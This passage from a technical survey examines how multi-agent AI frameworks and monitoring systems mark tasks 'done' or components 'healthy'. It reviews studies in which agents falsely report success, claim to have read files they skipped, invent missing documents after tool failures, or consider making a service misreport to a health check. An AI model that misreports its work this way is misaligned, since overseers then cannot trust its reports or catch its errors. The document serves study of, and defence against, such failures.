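The separation is sensible because a client needs to know whether there is a result to read, and there is one whether the tool ran and succeeded or ran and reported a problem. The flag comes with the result, so the client also receives the evidence, unlike in most of the arrangements above. The danger is that a developer or a model can easily take "completed" to mean that the tool did its job.

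The risk grows when an A2A agent calls MCP tools, as Ghumare expects A2A agents to do. In A2A, "completed" means success, and a task that ends with an error should be marked "failed". A program that copies an MCP task's status to an A2A task without reading isError would therefore turn a reported tool failure into a report of success, and the A2A client could not see the flag.

Even a client that reads the isError flag depends on whoever wrote the tool to set it correctly. A's original copy command stopped at a row limit without raising an error, so a tool built around it would have returned isError as false even though 600 records were missing.

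### When the status and the work came apart

Researchers have documented a few cases in which a framework's rule for deciding that a task is done led to a faulty result. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess program produced by ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company, such as programmer and reviewer. The reviewing agents made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, and did not test the program against the rules of chess. The program passed the review and counted as finished, but it had faults that appeared only when it ran. Much like A, the reviewers drew a poor inference from a real observation.

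A second case comes from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which agents estimated probabilities for a set of markets. In one configuration, the agents worked in sequence, each building on the previous agent's output. On market 32, the later agents did not check that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, and the pipeline committed to a confident probability. Each stage had received an input and produced an output, which is all such a pipeline needs to advance. The paper calls the result "false confidence" because the final number looked like the product of several stages of work but had little evidence behind it.

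A system can also wrongly reject finished work. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines a system in which several agents search for mathematical proofs and a verifier judges them. The verifier was "fail-closed", meaning that it counted an error in the checking process as a rejection, and it accepted a proof only if all checks agreed. A single technical fault could therefore cause it to reject a proof in which nobody had found an error. The system also kept criticism in its memory, so a mistaken rejection could influence later attempts. Agents reading that memory could not tell whether a rejection came from a careful reading or a crash.

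Failing closed is normally the right choice before an irreversible step, because a needless refusal usually does less harm than a wrong approval. But "rejected" needs a stated basis as much as "done" does. If the record had distinguished "the checker found a gap" from "the checker did not run", the agents could have tried the check again.

### How often these failures occur: the MAST study

The best-known attempt to count such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues built from the traces of seven systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The latest version, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces from programming, mathematics and general assistance tasks.

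Human experts first read a smaller set of traces and refined the categories until they could apply them consistently. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then applied the categories at scale, and its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups:

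- System design: disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and being unaware of the termination conditions.
- Misalignment between agents: resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
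- Task verification: premature termination, no or incomplete verification, and incorrect verification.

Premature termination made up 6.2 percent of the recorded failures, no or incomplete verification 8.2 percent, and incorrect verification 9.1 percent, for a total of 23.5 percent. In another 12.4 percent, agents were unaware of the termination conditions, which typically leads them to continue when they should stop. This was about twice as common as premature termination.

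*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still uses an older figure for the verification group's share, 21.30 percent, from an earlier version of MAST with a little over 200 traces. The difference is small, but anyone comparing papers should check which version each one cites.

The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how many tasks went wrong. MAST also has no category for a report that omits its basis. An ambiguous "done" might have caused a failure labeled as incomplete verification, where the receiver took the word as proof, or one labeled as withheld information, and the labels don't identify such cases. MAST therefore supports the claim that multi-agent systems often finish without adequate checks, but it can't show how many of those failures a clearer report would have prevented.

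The models in MAST, which include GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, are also several generations behind those that developers use in late 2026, and the mix of failures has probably changed. Better models don't change the stopping rules, which are part of the software. They will write "TERMINATE" too early less often, but when they do, the framework will still accept the word without evidence. Of the frameworks in this section, MAST covers only AG2 and, through Magentic-One, AutoGen, so its failure shares can't be applied directly to CrewAI, LangGraph or Claude Code.

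### What later studies found

*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finished without a crash or other hard error, and that people discovered the faults only by inspecting the output. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly returned incomplete answers, while GPT-4o mini tended to give complete answers with wrong facts. Both are small, older models. A short status would hide either fault. When several models judged the runs, their verdicts often matched on whether a run had succeeded but differed widely on the type of failure.

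Agents often fail to use or share available evidence that could have exposed the fault. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,430 traces in which agents mishandled tools or evidence. In 300 of them, an agent ignored a relevant result, left it out or did not share it with the agents that needed it. In 567, the answer rested on weak, invented or unsupported evidence. Agents misread a result in only 14.

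*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar finding from 95 published failures of multi-agent systems. In most of them, the trace already contained evidence that would have stopped the run if an agent had used it, so having a trace isn't enough to prevent failure. In about a third of cases, something in the run detected the fault, but the response never removed the fault's effects. In one part of one benchmark, the test software ended nearly half of the runs without any agent deciding that the work was finished. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch such faults in time, and the researchers used AI tools to annotate it.

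All of these systems ran under a single developer's control, or nearly so. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents with private memories that work for different parties, which is the situation A2A was designed for. Three of MAST's failure modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise there. Some others get worse, such as the distortion of a task's scope when one agent delegates it to another. An agent can then honestly report "completed" for a different task from the one the client wanted.

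### The systems compared

A general framework can't have built-in criteria for finishing every kind of job, from a migration to a chess program, so it treats a task as done when an event common to all jobs occurs, such as a message, a returned call or a changed field. Most of these frameworks let the developer, who knows what the finished job should look like, add a test before the next step. The table shows what happens without such a test.

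| System and version | Who sets the status | What the status rests on | What the receiver can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA request protocol, December 2002 | The agent that did the work | The agent's belief that it succeeded | The message, and any results the agent adds |
| AutoGen 0.2 and AG2 | The model, by writing a stop phrase | The presence of the phrase | The conversation |
| AutoGen 0.4, January 2025 | A termination condition chosen by the developer | A phrase, a count or a time limit | Calling program: all messages and the stop reason. Other agents: closing messages |
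| CrewAI, 2025 releases | The framework, when the model gives a final answer | The existence of an answer, which may be forced at the iteration limit | The next agent gets the answer's text |
| LangGraph, 2025 releases | The developer's rule for reaching the end node | In the usual single-agent rule, a message with no tool call | Whatever the developer keeps in the state |
| Claude Code subagent, 2026 | The subagent's model, by ending its turn | A message with no tool call | The final message, with the trace in a separate file |
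| Claude Code team, 2026 | The agent that did the task | That agent's own judgment | The task's status, and any message or file the agent leaves |
| A2A 1.0, March 2026 | The remote agent's program | In the sample code, the return of a call | The state, and any message or outputs, but not the remote agent's tools or memory |
| MCP tasks, July 2026 | The server that runs the tool | The existence of a result, even one that reports an error | The result, including the error flag |

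## What a report of "healthy" shows

"Healthy" describes a condition that can end a second after someone checks it, so a report of it goes out of date. A true claim that a task is "done" can stay true even if somebody damages the result the next day, because it refers to an event.

How soon a report of "healthy" goes out of date depends on how often the component fails. As an invented example, consider a service that breaks down at random about once every 30 days. If the report was correct when an agent made it, the chance that the service has failed since then is about 0.1 percent after an hour, 3 percent after a day and 21 percent after a week. A change to the system can make a report out of date much sooner. If agent C had tested the service just before agent B deleted the old table, C's report would have been wrong within a minute.

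"Healthy" also often means only that no problem has been reported. Someone or something has to mark a task as done, but a component can count as healthy by default. Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, checks them with automatic tests called probes. According to *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, part of its manual, if a developer hasn't defined a particular probe, Kubernetes treats its result as a success, so "healthy" in that case is an assumption made without testing the program. If a probe breaks down, the result is "unknown", and Kubernetes does nothing except check again.

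### What each check observes

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals. Its arrival shows that some part of the component could send a message at that moment. People infer that the rest of the component works too, but it may not. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper on faults in Microsoft's cloud service Azure, gives the example of a system whose request handler is stuck while the separate module that sends heartbeats keeps running. A monitor that relies on heartbeats would report this system as healthy even though it has failed for the clients that need it.

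They also describe real incidents in which virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) had severe network problems, for instance because of a faulty driver. The monitor did not detect these problems because the heartbeats were forwarded by a program on the physical machine, which could reach the virtual machines without using their external network. Recovery began only when a user reported the problem.

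A liveness probe is an external test that a program must pass to avoid a restart. It can catch a deadlock, in which a program runs but can't make progress. In Kubernetes, the developer can have the probe run a command, call a health function in the program, open a network connection or request a web page. The connection test passes if the port is open, even if the program closes the connection immediately. The web test checks only the numeric status code, so a page that reads "database unavailable" would pass if it had a success code. A redirect to a different host also counts as a success, although Kubernetes doesn't follow it.

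A readiness probe determines whether a program should receive users' requests. If the probe fails, Kubernetes stops sending traffic to the program but leaves it running. The probe can also test whether each required back-end service, such as a database, is available. But developers often use the same lightweight web request for liveness and readiness, in which case "ready" means little more than "alive".

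*Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly separates liveness checks, local checks and checks on dependencies. A load balancer distributes requests among servers. In the setup described in AWS's *Basic health reporting*, by default it treats a server as healthy if the server acknowledges a connection. A developer can make it request a page instead, but if the page is static or cached, the check won't reveal faults in the application behind it.

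An end-to-end transaction carries out a complete operation, such as logging in, as a user would, and compares the result with the expected one. A match shows that the operation worked once, for that user, at that time, but we can only infer that it will work for everyone else.

The results of all these checks can also be out of date. By default, Kubernetes runs a probe every 10 seconds and acts after three failures in a row, so a program that breaks just after passing a probe can count as healthy for about another half minute.

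| Check | What it observes | What people infer | Would it reveal the 600 missing records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Part of the component sent a message recently | The component is doing its work | No |
| Liveness probe | The program passed a simple test | The program doesn't need a restart | No |
| Readiness probe | The program, and perhaps its database, responded | Users' requests will succeed | No, unless the developer tests for them |
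| End-to-end transaction | One operation gave the right result | The operation works for all users | Only if the test uses a missing customer |

### What agent C could have found

Agent C's request to the service amounts to a liveness probe. A readiness probe that queried the database would have passed too, because the service was running properly and answering from the data it had.

A login test on a single customer would have been only slightly better. If C had picked one of the 10,000 customers at random, the chance that the customer's record was missing would have been 6 percent. With k random customers, the chance of finding at least one missing record is about 1 − 0.94<sup>k</sup>, which is 46 percent for 10 customers and 95 percent for 50.

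This works only if C has a list of customers that doesn't come from the new table. If C picks names from the new table, every login succeeds, because C is testing only the customers whose records arrived. Using a permanent test account can also hide the problem. If the copy ran from the oldest record to the newest, the missing 600 would be the newest customers, and logins with an old test account would still succeed.

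Comparing the row count with the expected 10,000 would certainly have exposed the gap. But that check would have tested the result of the migration, and C's job was only to test the service. The old table was also gone by then, so finding the gap would have helped only if the company had a backup.

### Why silence can't identify a dead process

If heartbeats stop, the component may have crashed or may only be slow. Chandra and Toueg's 1996 paper *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* addresses this problem in asynchronous systems, where messages and computation steps have no time limit.

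If a monitor has received nothing from a process for 60 seconds, the process may have crashed, or it may be running and its message will arrive a second later. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so no rule for interpreting the silence can be right in both. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the message could take longer still. Chandra and Toueg trace a well-known impossibility result to this difficulty: in an asynchronous system where even one process may crash, no deterministic method can guarantee that the other processes reach a common decision.

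Chandra and Toueg get around this with a failure detector that can make mistakes. Each process keeps its own list of processes that it suspects have crashed, and it can remove a name later. The lists may differ between processes. A detector could catch every crash by suspecting every process, or avoid false suspicions by suspecting none, but neither would be useful. They therefore require both completeness, which means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes, and accuracy, which limits how often it suspects working ones.

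The weakest kind of detector they consider has to meet only two conditions from some point on:

- At least one working process permanently suspects each crashed process.
- There is at least one working process that no working process suspects.

Such a detector can wrongly suspect other processes forever, but the processes can still use it to reach a common decision as long as a majority of them keep working.

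Engineers usually build failure detectors from timeouts. In Chandra and Toueg's example, every process q regularly sends the message "q-is-alive". Another process that waits too long for this message adds q to its list of suspects. If the message arrives later, that process removes q from the list and allows more time in future. Longer timeouts cause fewer false alarms but delay the discovery of real crashes.

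If a detector fails to meet even the weak conditions, the processes may never reach a decision, but they will not reach conflicting ones. Developers of agent systems can follow the same principle by ensuring that a wrong health report can delay work but not cause data loss. A health report can reasonably be used to choose which agent gets the next task, but it shouldn't be used to authorize an agent to delete a table.

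Timeouts work well for ordinary servers because they usually respond within a predictable time. Agents are closer to the asynchronous case, since a model call may take seconds, a tool call may take an hour, and a person may not approve a step until the next day. The theory also covers only crashes, so a process that keeps sending "q-is-alive" while it gives wrong answers never becomes a suspect.

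### Healthy to the monitor, broken for the user

Huang and colleagues call this kind of fault gray failure. A system has a gray failure when at least one application or person using it finds it unhealthy, while the observer inside the system that is responsible for detecting faults finds it healthy. When the observer does detect a fault, repairs can start, and if it detects the fault before users do, it may be able to fix it before they are affected. In a gray failure, users are affected but nothing triggers a repair.

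The 600 customers in the migration fit this definition. C is the observer and reports "healthy", but they can't log in.

A single test can easily miss a fault that users notice. Each message in a large data centre travels through one of several central switches. Suppose one of four switches drops some messages at random. A test message has a one in four chance of using that switch, and even then it will probably get through. But if a user's request needs answers from 20 servers, the chance that at least one message uses the faulty switch is 1 − (3/4)<sup>20</sup>, or 99.7 percent, and one lost message can delay the whole request.

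Automatic repairs can make such a failure worse. In one Azure incident, a data server was short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that decided where to store data. The program kept sending data to the server until the server crashed. After a reboot the server looked healthy, so it received more data and crashed again. Eventually a failure detector took it out of service, which increased the load on the remaining servers and caused more of them to fail in the same way.

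Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents in their experience, though they give no count. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024) were still presenting new case studies from Azure in a conference talk, also titled *Gray Failure*. The 2017 paper recommends monitoring several signs of health instead of just heartbeats, and combining observations from many parts of the system. Huang has since presented Panorama, a tool that turns a system's components into observers. However, frequent probes can burden a system that is already struggling, and a provider can't measure everything that every customer's application needs.

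### Agents that loop or wait while their status reads "working"

An agent that reports on a service adds its own interpretation to the result of the check. For example, the coding agent that reported "deployed and healthy" based its report on a result for an older version. The service's own answer to the check may also be wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents considered making a service misreport its identity to a health check.

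Agents also need monitoring. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format for agents to report their state to a status server. They argue that a yes-or-no health check doesn't suit agents, because an agent's process can run perfectly while the agent is waiting for a person's approval, out of budget or blocked by a model provider's request limit. ASP therefore reports the agent's health separately from the state of each task. It is a version 0.1 proposal that no standards body has reviewed.

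Under ASP, health reports expire. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and if the server receives none for 2.5 times that interval, it marks the agent as unreachable. For an agent with a 10-second interval, this takes 25 seconds. At the longest interval allowed, 300 seconds, a dead agent can keep its last status for twelve and a half minutes. Once the server has marked an agent as unreachable, it should keep the agent's last known task visible but label it as stale.

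Heartbeats alone wouldn't reveal a stuck agent. An agent that sends them from a separate thread (a part of the program that runs independently) can keep reporting "healthy" while its main loop is blocked, so ASP recommends sending heartbeats from the main loop. The agent can optionally include a counter that goes up with every completed step, such as a model call or tool call. If a task's status is "working" but the counter hasn't moved for a set time, the server marks the agent as stalled.

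This would catch a blocked agent but not necessarily one that loops. Suppose agent A's copy command fails and A runs it again every 30 seconds. Each attempt counts as a completed step, so the counter keeps rising while no records move. ASP also, sensibly, doesn't treat an agent as stalled if it is waiting for input or for work it has delegated, but this means two agents could wait for each other indefinitely. An optional limit on a task's total duration could end both the loop and the wait, but only after the time runs out.

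ASP also lets other agents report what they see. If calls to an agent keep timing out, the server shows the other agents' reports of this alongside the agent's own claim of "healthy", so a receiver can see the disagreement. Every report names its source, such as the agent itself, a peer or a supervisor. That tells the receiver who made the claim, but not how they came to it. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that programs reporting on an agent's behalf leave a state blank if they can't observe it.

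None of this shows whether an agent's work is good. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of gray failure to agents that respond normally but have become persistently worse at some tasks, for instance because of a faulty tool, outdated memory or a change in the underlying model. A single wrong answer doesn't count as gray failure, since healthy agents make mistakes too.

In their system, neighbouring agents with the relevant skills review every piece of work before anyone uses it. One reviewer scores the work three times, and if the scores are low or inconsistent, two reviewers discuss the work and can replace it. An agent whose scores stay below those of its peers stops receiving normal work until test tasks show that it has recovered.

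The researchers tested this on benchmark questions and caused the failures themselves by switching the models behind some agents. While those agents were impaired, the system answered 83.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 80.7 percent for the best alternative, and used less than half as many tokens. The gain in accuracy is modest, but the system assesses health from the work itself. A reviewer can check a benchmark answer from its text alone, but would also have to look at the table to check agent A's work.

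### Health scores for agents

Some systems combine many signals into one number. Marcus' *What Happens When Someone Queries Agent Status* documents software that assigns tasks to agents and tracks their progress. In its worked example, an agent called "Alice Backend" has a health score of 0.91, a grade of "A-" and a status of "excellent".

The score combines four groups of inputs: the state of the agent's assignments, its communication, its past performance and its predicted risks. Assignment state includes whether the agent's leases (time-limited claims on tasks) are still valid and how regularly it sends updates. Communication includes how clearly the agent writes, and the predicted risks include a 12 percent chance of burnout. Past performance includes a quality score of 0.92, but the documentation doesn't explain what anyone inspected to arrive at it.

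Agent A could score very well on such a measure because it held a valid lease, finished promptly and reported clearly. A high score would be evidence that A is usually reliable, but it would be the same whether A had copied 9,400 records or 10,000.

A combined score also hides which input is weak. If the four groups counted equally, four scores of 0.91 would average 0.91, and so would three scores of 0.98 and one of 0.70. An orchestrator that reads only the combined score can't tell these two cases apart, although the agent with the 0.70 may have a serious problem.

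Missing information can also look like good news. The sample code treats most missing scores as zero, but it treats a missing performance trend as "stable" and a missing list of alerts as an empty one. If the monitoring software returned no alert data, the report would show no alerts for that agent.

The figures are illustrations from the documentation, and a real installation may calculate the score differently. The example still shows how people or orchestrators might use the score. The sample report recommends giving the agent another 7.5 hours of work that week, partly because of its "excellent performance", and suggests assessing it again seven days later.

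## How often completion claims are wrong, and why

An orchestrator that reads "done" needs the probability that the claim is false, which is p in the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile. Most studies instead measure the share of failed runs that agents reported as successes, and the two rates can differ widely.

*CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, reports 331 completion claims, of which 267 were correct and 64 (19 percent) were wrong. It also reports 71 failed runs. If all 64 wrong claims came from those runs, as the totals suggest, the agents reported 90 percent of their failures as successes. An agent that rarely fails can misreport nearly all of its failures even though most of its completion claims are correct.

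The claims also became less reliable as runs got longer, so an orchestrator that trusts them is most likely to be misled on long jobs. The opposite error was less common. In 23 runs, the agent solved the task but never said so.

### False success in customer service and everyday apps

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two benchmarks. In one, tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer or a telecom company, for instance by changing a flight or issuing a refund. Advani analyzed 9,876 published runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program compares the final state of the database with what the task required, so success doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Of these runs, 1,730 failed.

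Advani then used text patterns to sort the failures by the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" marked a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both sets of patterns, or neither, counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In one false success, the agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either.

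A human annotator read 200 of the runs and agreed with the patterns on 91.5 percent. But the patterns don't identify which action a message refers to. If an agent cancelled one booking, forgot a second and wrote "your booking has been cancelled", the run would count as a false success, although the message is true of the first booking.

False successes made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer can also check the state of things, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the benchmark where the customer can do this, and it also differs from the others in other ways. The rate also varied by model, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.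 Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers, but its reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

In the other benchmark, AppWorld, agents write programs that use email, payment, music and shopping apps. At the end, an agent can write "success" or "fail" to a status field in a database, so Advani needed no text patterns. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8 percent) had the status "success". The models, GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, are several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

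Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2 percent of failures on easy AppWorld tasks and 70.1 percent on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that made false claims had made more calls than the others, so stopping early doesn't seem to explain false claims in general.

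The 1,879 runs come from only two of the four agent architectures in the published data. The other two, react and plan_exec, wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". If a run stopped midway, the field stayed empty. Advani left these architectures out because the field showed whether the agent had reached the end of its procedure, but not whether the task had succeeded.

Like MAST's percentages, Advani's are shares of failures. The published counts also allow a rough estimate of what a receiver wants to know:

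| Runs | Failures reported as success | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 45% | about 11% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 47% | about 12% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two architectures | 75.8% | about 71% |
| *CURA* | about 90% | 19% |

The tau2-bench estimates in the last column assume that every successful run ended with a claim of success, and they leave out the ambiguous failures. Under the earlier rule, a reliable check on an airline agent's "done" is worthwhile if the loss from acting on a false claim would be more than about nine times the cost of the check. For a telecom agent, the loss would have to be more than 200 times that cost. Because p varies so much between agents, a developer has to measure it on the job in question before using the rule.

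### Judges and simple classifiers

Developers often ask another language model to read the trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges, with five prompts, on a sample of tau2-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

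The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the run without the agent's closing message; with the message, it scored 0.58. Advani also gave judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and the best score was still 0.63. The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of completion. Three of them rated runs with phrases like "successfully" as much more complete than runs with phrases like "I cannot", even though both groups had failed.

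A simple classifier that weighs words and pairs of words did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes around four seconds. But it learns the vocabulary of one kind of job, so when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, a linear version recovered to about 0.8.

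Advani reports that if a reviewer can read 10 percent of runs, the classifier finds 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge finds 13 percent. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the published figures imply that the two were tested on different samples. Nearly half of the runs in the judges' sample were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the runs could find at most about a fifth of them. Only about 7 percent of the runs in the classifier's sample were false successes, so flagging a tenth could find all of them.

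On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but every run in that test had failed, so a perfect judge would have called them all failures and scored about 0.5. The classifier only had to separate agents that had written "success" from agents that had written "fail", which the status field already showed. The main evidence against judges is therefore their tau2-bench scores, which show that a developer who relies on a model to read a conversation and spot false successes will miss many of them. Advani recommends the classifier only for choosing which runs to review, since half of the runs it flags at the 10 percent level are false alarms.

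### OverclaimBench: agents that skip files and say they read them

A false success can be an honest mistake by an agent that did all the work but got it wrong. Smyth and colleagues built a set of tests, OverclaimBench, to examine the narrower question of whether agents did the work they say they did.

In the five tests, agents review files to audit a billing service's security, check an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's next weeks from its backlog. Each review covers 100 to 519 files. The researchers broke no tools and hid no inputs, and they kept each set of files small enough to fit in the context of all eight proprietary models. They also asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review.

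To measure coverage, the researchers found the lines that occur in only one file of a collection. A file counted as read if any of its unique lines appeared in the tool output of the agent or its subagents. This test is lenient, because an agent that saw one unique line of a thousand-line file got credit for the whole file.

The twelve models tested included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and four open-weight models. Each model did each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three reviews involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of those runs.

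Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent misled the reader. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent and didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent. It disclosed the gap in the other 19.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 misled the reader least often, in 59 percent of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna most often, in 96 percent.

In these tests, more than half of all claims of a complete review were false. Agents made 409 false claims, and at most 366 could have been true, because only 366 runs covered every file.

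The difference between what agents reported reading and what they had opened ranged from small to enormous. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. Reviewing the same service, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had opened only 136, and a reader could easily think it had read them all. Claude Opus 5 gave a useful report in another run, saying that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap.

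The researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection. One was itself a false success, a nightly backup job that reported success although part of it had been failing for weeks. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that covered every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their readers knew to look further. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time if they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8 percent of the time if they hadn't. They missed defects because they left files unread, not because they made a false claim, but the claim hid the gap from readers.

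These rates come from five demanding tasks and shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. The researchers used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They also used a model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether each incomplete review contained a false claim, an omission or a disclosure. Its task was easier than that of Advani's judges, since it received the list of unread files and only had to compare it with the report. It judged each incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 percent of cases, which shows that it was consistent but doesn't establish that its verdicts were correct.

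### Adding subagents

If agents skip files because a review is long, dividing it among subagents should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs. Their instructions required the main agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents in half the runs and forbade delegation in the other half.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
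|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that misled, including omissions | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents clearly improved the work and reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But agents disclosed the gap in only about 6 percent of incomplete reviews when they used subagents, compared with 19 percent when they didn't. The change was significant for the Claude models. The GPT models had misled in almost all of their incomplete reviews even without subagents, so they had little room to get worse.

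The experiment doesn't establish that delegating makes an agent less candid. The reviews that stayed incomplete despite the extra readers may be unusual. For instance, they may have missed only a file or two, with nothing to alert the main agent. The main agent may also have repeated a subagent's claim of full coverage without checking it. Either way, someone who gets a report from an orchestrator with subagents can expect better coverage but shouldn't expect to be told about the gaps.

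### False reports in real use

Benchmarks can exaggerate the problem, so evidence from ordinary work is useful. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. A model searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass removed those the conversation didn't support. In 22.58 percent of the 16,118 remaining episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, an agent might say that an upload or a test had succeeded, and the next turn would show that it hadn't.

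This is a share of visible disputes, not of sessions or claims. If a developer believed a false "done" or quietly fixed the problem, the log contains no dispute to count. The sessions also come from people who chose to publish their logs, and may not be typical.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, disputes became less frequent overall, but the share that involved misreporting rose. Agents may be improving faster at writing code than at describing what they did. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise was statistically significant for all sessions together but not for code-editor sessions or command-line sessions separately.

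Most of the disputes did no harm beyond lost time and trust, and the researchers credit the developers for that. Among disputes whose logs showed how they ended, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3 percent. A multi-agent system may have no developer reading each message, so such errors can last longer.

*K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, also found that overclaiming was the most common fault. Three model judges assessed each of 1,602 runs and noted overclaiming in 31.4 percent of their assessments. The judges often disagreed, so at least one found it in 54.4 percent of runs but all three found it in only 12.9 percent. The true rate could be anywhere in that range, depending on how strictly one reads a claim.

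### Tasks that agents cannot complete

Skipping a file in a long review is partly a matter of effort. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents report when more effort can't complete the task. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something essential was broken or missing. They define "upward deception" as a final report that indicates success when the trace doesn't. This is the same mismatch as in a false success, and despite the name, it doesn't require intent to deceive.

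The tasks were of five types:

- The agent's tool for opening a file was broken. On average, agents failed to report this in 62.5 percent of runs, from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi-k2.
- The file opened but didn't contain the necessary information. Agents gave an answer without reporting the gap in 76 percent of runs.
- The file was unreadable, but a similarly named file in the same folder appeared to contain the answer. Agents used the other file without saying so in 54 percent of runs.
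- The agent had to download a document and then do a further task, but it had no download tool. In 72 percent of runs it didn't report the failed download, and in 22 percent it wrote the missing document itself with no sign that the contents were invented.
- The document to be downloaded didn't exist. Agents failed to report this in 61 percent of runs and invented the document in 45 percent.

In the last two cases, an invented file could be worse than a false message. An agent that later opens the folder will find a document with the right name. If it reads the document, it will have observed the file but not that an earlier agent made it up.

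The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them, GPT-5, was also the judge. The rates measure what agents report once a task has become impossible, so they don't indicate how often tasks become impossible in practice.

### Causes that experiments have tested

Researchers can test a suspected cause of wrong completion claims by changing one thing in the agent's situation and measuring how its reports change. The clearest results concern the output of the agent's tools and the answers its instructions allow.

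Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance. The tool always returned something unusable, either an error or the status "ok" with a value that was corrupted, out of date or blacked out. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or declined to answer and gave a false reason.

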